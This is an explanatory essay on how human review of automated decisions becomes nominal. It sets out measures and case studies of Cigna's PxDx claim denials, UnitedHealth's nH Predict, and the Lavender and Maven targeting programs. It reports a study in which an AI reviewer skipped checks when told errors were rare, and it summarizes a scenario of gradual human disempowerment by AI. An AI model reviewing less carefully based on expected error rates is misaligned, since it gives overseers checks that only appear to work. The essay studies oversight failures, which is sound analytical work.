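# Human review that continues in form after it has stopped working

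## How to tell whether a human review still works

In human review of automated decisions, a machine recommends an outcome and a person has to approve it before it takes effect. Lawyers and engineers often call that person the "human in the loop". Insurers use such reviewers for medical claims, armies for targets, banks for loans and courts for bail, often because a law requires it. Reviews that look the same on paper can be very different in practice. *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes two job applicants. A hiring manager considers the first applicant's automated score together with their profile and answers. The second applicant has a low score, and a hiring manager rejects them with a click. A person formally made both decisions, but if the software scored the second applicant wrongly,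 the click did nothing to reveal the mistake.

An organization can lose human review in two ways. *Formal removal* happens when the rules stop requiring a person to approve the machine's decision, as when a bank starts issuing small loans automatically. It usually leaves a dated document. In *de facto removal*, a person must still approve the decision, but the approval no longer changes outcomes or catches errors. This happens without an announcement, and often without anyone deciding on it. *Nominal review* is review that the organization still records as done after de facto removal.

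Since no document marks the moment when a review becomes nominal, an outsider has to infer it from measurements.

### Three measures and a worked example

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the machine's recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. This rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because any decision log contains it, but it is also easy to misread. Reviewers may agree with a machine 99.9% of the time because they have stopped looking, or because the machine is nearly always right.

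To tell these apart, one needs to know the machine's *reliability*, which is how often its output is right, by a stated standard, on the cases it handles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison shows the most errors the reviewers can have caught. If 30 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and reviewers override only five, at least 25 errors went through. The reviewers may have caught fewer than five, because some of the recommendations they overrode may have been correct.

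Suppose again that a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 27 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, so she approves 97.3%. Her colleague opens no files and rejects 30 recommendations at random. He approves 97%, but catches only 0.9 errors on average, because 3% of the recommendations he rejects are likely to be wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
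|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Real errors caught, of 30 | 27 | about 1 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | about 29 |
| Seeded errors caught, if there are 20 | about 18 | fewer than 1 |

The two reviewers' approval rates look alike. Comparing their override rates with the machine's error rate favors the random reviewer, whose 3% matches it exactly, over the careful reviewer, whose 2.7% falls a little short. A high override rate would not be reassuring either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight, and asks auditors to also read individual cases and the reasons for each rejection. A second expert who reviewed the 30 rejected files independently would soon identify the random reviewer, but would learn nothing about the errors that either reviewer had approved.

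*Review time* is the time a reviewer spends on one decision. An investigator can measure it directly or infer it from volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, expresses the inference as an inequality. Real review of every output is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in some period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If the 1,000 recommendations arrive every week and each needs ten minutes, the reviewers need about 167 hours a week. One person working 40 hours has 2.4 minutes per recommendation. If V × L stays above C for long, at least part of the organization's caseload gets only nominal review.

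A short review time is strong evidence that the review has stopped working only if someone has established how long a competent reviewer takes to find the errors in question, since an expert may need only seconds for a simple file. Average review times can also mislead, because a reviewer who skims 900 files and studies 100 can have the same average as one who half-reads all 1,000.

A long review time is weak evidence that a review works, because the reviewer can spend that time checking the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent, a program that writes and changes software on its own. They missed defects that triggered no warning, but were still confident. They had run generic checks when they needed tests for the specific thing that might have gone wrong.

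The third measure is the *seeded error*, a mistake that somebody deliberately puts among the cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Of the three measures, only this one distinguishes the careful reviewer from the random one in the example. Twenty seeded errors would be plenty, because the careful reviewer would catch about 18 and the random one would most likely catch none or one. The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* already includes this idea among its options, as "mystery shopping" exercises in which the organization gives its reviewers deliberately misleading information.

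Mistakes seeded to test a review have to resemble natural ones, but people tend to invent mistakes that are easy to spot. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, acknowledges that seeded defects can overstate detection. The plan was to check the study's seeded results against natural errors, but none were found.

In the same study, the reviewer, an AI model, looked things up more often when it expected more errors. When the researchers told it that 3% of items were wrong and the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true figure, it looked something up in all 40. If people respond similarly, an announced test will measure how they review when they know they are being tested. Planting errors also has practical limits. Someone must withdraw a planted denial of benefits before it reaches a real claimant,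 and for some decisions, such as a military strike, nobody would plant an error in live work.

Where seeding is impossible, an organization can track real defects instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of AI-generated research work, whether a person reviewed it, what defects it turned out to have, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, after review or only once the work was in use. This avoids artificial mistakes, but it counts only the defects that eventually surface. Faulty software tends to break, but a lender never learns that a borrower it wrongly refused would have repaid the loan.

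As another check, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. How often these first judgements differ from the machine's helps to distinguish a reviewer who agrees with it from one who defers to it.

Organizations are prone to miss the decline of their own reviews because a weaker review finds fewer errors, which makes the machine look more reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* uses p for the machine's error probability and d for the share of errors that review detects. Among V cases, the organization observes, and can respond to, only Vpd errors, while Vp(1 − d) slip through. It learns of 27 mistakes from the careful reviewer, which gives it cause to worry about its machine, but of none from a reviewer who approves everything.

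### What else a reviewer may be there to do

So far the test has been whether the reviewer catches errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which they want. The most obvious is correcting the machine, but a person may also be there to give reasons, so that someone who loses a job or a parole hearing can decide whether to accept the result or contest it. Some Europeans regard a human decision-maker as a fundamental right because they think a purely automated judgement treats its subject as an object. In that case the reviewer's job is to show respect. Lawmakers may even want a reviewer in order to slow the process down. Requiring a person to approve every trade would reduce the advantage of high-frequency trading, even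 if that person never refused one.

A reviewer may also be there to take the blame. Somebody should answer for a decision, and a reviewer with the authority, information and time to change it can fairly do so. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who takes on the legal and moral responsibility without any of these. They also list other roles for reviewers: taking over in an emergency, linking the system to its users, preserving a job, and merely serving as proof that something has been done. They suspect that many human reviewers now do the last. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, would add handling special cases.

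A review can fail at one purpose and still serve another. A clerk who signs every denial unread catches no errors, but while the denials wait for a signature, someone else may notice that the software has gone wrong. A doctor may reliably catch a program's mistakes but be unable to tell a patient how the program reached its conclusions. De facto removal, as defined above, concerns only outcomes and errors, so an organization with an override rate near zero may reply that its reviewers serve some other purpose. That answer is fair if the organization named the purpose beforehand and can show that the reviewers achieve it.

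Of the jobs a human review does, absorbing blame is the one that continues most easily, since it takes only a reviewer's name on the form. A failed review can therefore be worse than none. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly cannot do the supervision the policies require. The policies then give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the lowest-ranking person involved. Green judged the policies against existing research on how people work with algorithms. That is good reason to doubt an untested review, but finding out whether a particular office's review works still requires measuring it.

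### Why a review can outlive its function

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation for why an organization would keep paying for a check that no longer works. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, posts and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them to. Having the expected structure brings legitimacy and resources, which help the organization survive whether or not the structure improves the work. When the structure gets in the way of the work, the organization keeps both and loosens the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. In their example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

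A required human approval satisfies the regulator and reassures the public. Careful reading takes time, and reviewers under pressure to save time cut back on it because no outsider sees it. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations that keep up a procedure for the sake of legitimacy try to minimize inspection and evaluation, since an inspection might reveal the gap between the procedure and the actual work. If they are right, seeded-error tests, which plant mistakes for reviewers to catch, should be rarest in the offices that most need them, and a lack of damaging figures is weak evidence that a review works.

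Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling was fraud, and they took no position on whether it is bad for society overall. People inside such organizations often act in good faith and make things work informally. The theory gives a reason to expect nominal review, but it cannot establish that any particular review is nominal.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, consider the same gap from the perspective of the person who receives the decision. They ask separately whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. Both are true of a traditional court, and neither is true of a lottery draw. Some products advertised as automatic depend on hidden workers. They call the remaining combination, in which a person appears to decide but does not, "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for features that imitate an older device, such as the shutter click of a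 phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who rejects a driver's paperwork and explains that no exceptions are possible.

That clerk has no power to override anything. Many nominal reviewers do have that power but have stopped using it, which is harder to see from outside and, in principle, easier to fix. The harms that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe arise in both cases. The applicant misjudges what an appeal to the official could achieve, and the public never debates whether it wants the decision automated because it believes a person still makes it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that keeping a person as the apparent decision-maker can ease a transition to full automation, but they would not defend it as a permanent arrangement.

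### Why the order of events matters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing it. These systems serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems have needed human labour and thought to run. As machines become better and cheaper at the work, firms and governments that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not, and people lose influence as they become less needed. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful".

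In this account, the machines' growing competence drives the change. A reliability threshold can roughly predict when people will lose control of a kind of decision if they keep reviewing it until somebody has measured the machine and found it good enough for them to formally remove review. But if review usually lapses earlier, while the machine still gets 30 cases in 1,000 wrong, people lose control before the machine reaches the threshold, so the threshold is a poor guide to the timing. Reliability would still determine how much harm the lapse does.

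The order also affects how much the argument has to assume. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Human review can lapse without further progress, with the machine an office already has.

A clerk leaving files unread is a much smaller problem than the disempowerment of humanity, and a lapse in one office may not be permanent. A manager can hire more reviewers or start planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems weakens the skills supervision requires, so the reviewers may not be able to resume where they left off.

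When review stops working, the organization also loses the evidence it would need to justify formally removing it. According to *Counting the Bandages*, an organization may skip review only after about 3/q audited cases without an error, where q is the highest error rate it can tolerate. (At an error rate of q, the chance of n clean cases in a row is roughly e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q.) If it can tolerate one error in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean audits. The cases count only if whoever audited them would have noticed a mistake, so an organization whose review has become nominal may have 3,000 approvals on file and still know almost nothing about how reliable its machine is.

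## Health insurers: claim denials signed in seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider not "medically necessary". Many states require a doctor to review the claim first, so insurers employ doctors called medical directors. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. The reporters had seen internal spreadsheets that recorded how many claims each medical director denied and how fast.

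### How PxDx worked

Cigna called its system for checking claims PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor who billed Cigna put one code on the claim for the procedure and another for the diagnosis behind it. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it accepted as a reason, and software checked each claim's diagnosis against the list. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched. The software marked the rest for denial and sent them to a medical director, who signed off on whole batches electronically. Cigna then sent each patient a letter with the medical director's signature, saying that the procedure had not been medically necessary.

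Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records in this process. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, less than a third of what one doctor working 40 hours a week would work in two months. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at the average pace.

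Even if the doctors had spent all 100 hours on the difficult cases, they could have given two minutes each to only 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total. Spending two minutes on every claim would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of nearly 30 full-time doctors.

Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. Ordinarily, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it before Cigna could deny it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, so for cheap tests it cost less to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nervous system test to the PxDx list, and it went on to do so. At the time it was paying every claim for the test without looking at the file. An internal presentation estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have used up that saving,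 so the denials would save money only if almost nobody spent time on them.

Cigna had been paying claims like these without examining them, so there was no working review to decay. When it began to deny them, still without examining them, it needed a doctor's name on each denial made on medical grounds. Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the denials. Another former official who helped conceive the program said that the team thought it might be in a legal gray zone, and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The program was designed to run without actual review by a doctor. The internal documents that ProPublica describes contain estimates of savings, appeals and customer annoyance, but no measurement of how often a mismatched code meant that the patient had not needed the test.

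### Cigna's defence

Cigna rejects this account. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. On a web page titled *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna makes several further points:

- PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically. The denials are less than 1% of all its claims.
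- The patient has already had the treatment, so Cigna is denying payment and not care. Doctors in its network should not bill the patient for what it refuses to pay.
- The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.
- The software only matches codes, and Medicare, the federal program for older people, does something similar.
- Savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

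Cigna also said that a doctor individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in the trade publication Becker's. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed with patients suing the company, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

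Most of these points show that the harm PxDx could do was limited, since refusing to pay for a vitamin D test is less serious than refusing an operation, but they don't show whether the doctors were reviewing anything. The 94% are claims that software paid without a doctor. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica says how often the medical directors overrode the software and paid one of the remaining claims, which is the relevant figure. The limit of 50 claims is consistent with the spreadsheets, because a batch of 50 takes one minute at 1.2 seconds each.

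The comparison with Medicare weakens Cigna's case. ProPublica points out that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not deny payment on medical grounds. Cigna says its process improves on Medicare's because a medical director looks at each mismatch, but if that look lasts about a second, it is hard to see how it is an improvement.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor had nothing to judge. In its motion to dismiss the patients' suit, Cigna (2024) drew on Muney's explanation that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". Checking a code against a list takes a second, and a computer does it better than a doctor. The software was probably almost always right about whether a diagnosis was on the list. But the letters told patients that their care had not been medically necessary, and nobody has published a figure for how often the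 software was right about that. In its answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether services were medically necessary.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. One case is weak evidence of how common such errors were, but it suggests that more time for review would not have been enough, since the second doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still reached the wrong answer.

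### The suits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because medical directors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

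At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the 1.2-second figure is accurate. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the terms of their plans that covered the treatment. The remaining legal claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so a trial could settle whether doctors reviewed the insurance claims without settling how many denials were wrong.

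Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, turned out not to have had PxDx denials. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials come with a particular letter and that these three patients had not received it. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, because they could not tell from outside the company whether software had made the decision.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its employees were giving testimony that will be shared with a parallel suit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the patients' request to represent everyone in their position. The existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027.

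### nH Predict and the penalty for disagreeing

Reviewers at UnitedHealth seem to have had time to disagree with the software, but also a reason not to. The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed it, and UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive Medicare benefits. Case managers follow the patient's progress, and if they think coverage should end, a medical director decides whether to issue the denial.

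*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), published by the health news site STAT, described internal targets for the case managers. Supervisors at first wanted patients' stays to be within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 they narrowed this to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide for planning care and did not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions were based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

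Cigna also pressured its doctors. It sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a medical director, was warned in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. But Cigna measured speed, whereas naviHealth's target concerned the decision itself. An extra hour per patient would have helped a conscientious doctor at Cigna, but it would have done little to help a naviHealth case manager who already knew that a patient could not manage the stairs at home and would miss the target by acting on that knowledge.

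Such a target also makes it hard to judge the program's accuracy. If coverage ends on the predicted day, many patients will leave on or near that day because they cannot pay for more, and the prediction will look accurate in the records. A low override rate will then show only that staff followed the target. To learn how reliable nH Predict is, an insurer would have to look at what happened to patients afterwards, or compare the predictions with stays that the program had not influenced.

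In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report by its majority staff on three large Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing homes was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Denials rose as the company automated more of its process and gave naviHealth a larger role in it. The timing suggests a link, but we can't tell from denial rates alone how much of the increase was due to nH Predict rather than other changes, or which denials were wrong.

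The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its own insurance contracts, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued an *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) on the families' request for internal documents. The order granted all or part of six of the seven categories they requested, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

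UnitedHealth then asked to add the defence that awarding damages would amount to changing a price regulators had approved. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the defence on September 1, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until October 14 to name their experts. The court had not yet ruled on whether the software or the doctors had made the decisions.

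### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

The Lokken complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and it treats this as nH Predict's error rate. It also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal is decided correctly, the share of denials that are wrong is at least ar and at most ar + (1 − a). In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans. ProPublica reported that patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appeals succeeded. If those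 appeals were decided correctly, between about 16% and 96% of the refusals were wrong. McMorris Rodgers suggested that PxDx might be producing similar mistakes, but this range doesn't apply to PxDx, which handled bills for treatment that patients had already had.

People who appeal are also more likely than other patients to have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor willing to write letters. Van Terheyden was a doctor himself. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said the company knew that many would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. The Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

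The assumption that appeals reach the correct result is doubtful. Van Terheyden appealed twice over the same blood test, and the first appeal failed while the second succeeded. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor supplies a missing record or corrects a code. In that case, the original denial may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

A better method is to draw denials at random and have independent doctors read the files. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*, using denials from 15 large insurers during one week in 2019. About 13% of the refusals to authorize treatment in advance were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a serious error rate for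 people who have just left hospital, but it is far below 80% or 90%. No one has published such a sample for PxDx or nH Predict.

### The doctor's place in the law

Legislators have responded to automated denials by strengthening the requirement for a doctor's review rather than removing it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

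California already required a clinician to make the decision when Cigna was using PxDx, as the suit against the company shows, so repeating that requirement would have changed little. The law's list of things to consider adds more, because a doctor who sees only two codes cannot have considered a patient's medical history. The list sets a minimum for the evidence a doctor must consider, though the law doesn't say how long the review must take.

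Other states followed in 2025. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part. Maryland does not let software replace the clinician's role, and Nebraska does not let it be the sole basis for a denial. None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per doctor. An insurer could write procedures that comply with them and still give a reviewer 60,000 claims a month, until someone asked for records showing which files the reviewer had opened.

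State laws also do not cover many patients. They generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, even when an insurer such as Cigna handles the claims. They do not govern coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care. The insurer has to assess the individual patient, and a doctor or other suitable professional has to review the denial before it goes out. The agency's guidance did not address performance targets for the staff who make those assessments.

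## Officers approving targets chosen by software

Armies also use software to propose decisions that a person must approve, but no outsider has published military records like Cigna's spreadsheets. The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

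### What the officers said about Lavender

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that such a program might count, like being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its longest, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 people.

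In earlier wars, before Israeli officers could bomb someone at home, they had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. They could manage this for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, including the junior members, whom it had never routinely tracked.

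At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone. The officers said the only remaining check for suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

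B. also said that at first "we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," but that at some point the officers came to rely on the system and checked only the target's sex. If he is right, people judged Lavender's choices, found them mostly correct and then stopped judging them, while their approval remained part of the procedure. This is one man's recollection, and it is unclear whether his "checks" covered every target or only the army's sample.

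The remaining check was unlikely to catch a mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. All of these men would pass the check, however long the officer listened to the voice on the line. So d, the share of errors that review detects, was close to zero for the most common kind of error, and the people who designed the check could have known this in advance.

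If 10% of a list of 37,000 people was wrong, that is 3,700 people, but the true number could be quite different. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the 10% came from a sample taken at one particular threshold. With 300 targets, chance alone would shift a result of 90% by only about three points either way, so the sample was big enough for its purpose. But B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. That would add people who resembled known militants less closely, and errors among them were probably more common. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter. One officer said the data used to train Lavender included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

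Cigna's doctors had far too many claims to read. Workload explains B.'s 20-second checks less well, because 50 of them take only 17 minutes. The army saved time by skipping the investigation that used to come before an approval. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would have taken 100 analysts about a month, working 12 hours a day.

Some of the officers defended trading accuracy for speed. One said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one accepts the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. B.'s point is a serious argument against assuming that more human judgement would have saved lives, but it is a weaker defence of the 20-second check, which used almost none of the officer's judgement.

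Before a strike, someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The officers said this decision also became more mechanical. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army instead permitted a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant. One put the number at 15 and the other at 20.

### The Israeli army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in the reporting as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the people in it were not confirmed targets. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions, and each strike requires an individual assessment of the harm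 to civilians.

| Question | The officers | The IDF | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software predict who was a militant? | Yes, with a score from 1 to 100 | No, it was a database | Hardly |
| Did being on the list make someone a target? | In effect yes, for men | No | Yes, if practice differed from the rules |
| Did an analyst examine each target independently? | No, only the target's sex | The directives require it | Yes, if commanders waived the directives or staff ignored them |
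| Did anyone weigh civilian harm case by case? | Often not, because a preset number applied | Procedures require it | Yes, if practice differed from the rules |

There is some evidence besides the officers' word that the army has used software to predict who is a militant. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021. He did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with a statement that the army doesn't try to predict who is a militant.

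In most of the other disagreements, one account describes the rules and the other describes what staff did. Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher who tries to reconcile the accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. He hypothesises that the army built these tools to help analysts, and that staff began to treat the output as validation under the pressure of the war. This would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, where the procedure stays intact on paper while the work goes on without it. The hypothesis fits both accounts, but nobody has tested it.

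Elliott cites the pace of bombing in support of the hypothesis. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates, generously in his view, that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets properly. By his figures, a lawyer could have spent about 17 minutes on each target. That may well be too little, but it is 50 times as long as B.'s check. The 100 hours also ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender, and some of the targets were probably sites the army had validated before the war. The pace is therefore evidence of general haste, but only weak evidence of how officers reviewed Lavender's targets.

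Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that anonymous sources may lack broad knowledge or have their own motives. The six officers could be describing only their own units. Their agreement on the main points makes it less likely that they invented their accounts, but it does not show what was typical. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to the investigation, repeats the error rate and the 20-second figure from the same interviews, so it adds no independent confirmation.

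Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding concerns the tools' reliability more than how officers reviewed their output. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The useful records for assessing the officers' review would be override rates and review times, like the ones that exposed Cigna. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders do sometimes reject proposed targets, but Elliott reports no figure.

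### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American targeting program is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone and radar data and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that draws on Reuters, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in the 2026 war with Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" can mean anything from finding the target to handling paperwork. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could cut hours or days of work to seconds. There are no public figures for how long those humans take to decide or how often they refuse.

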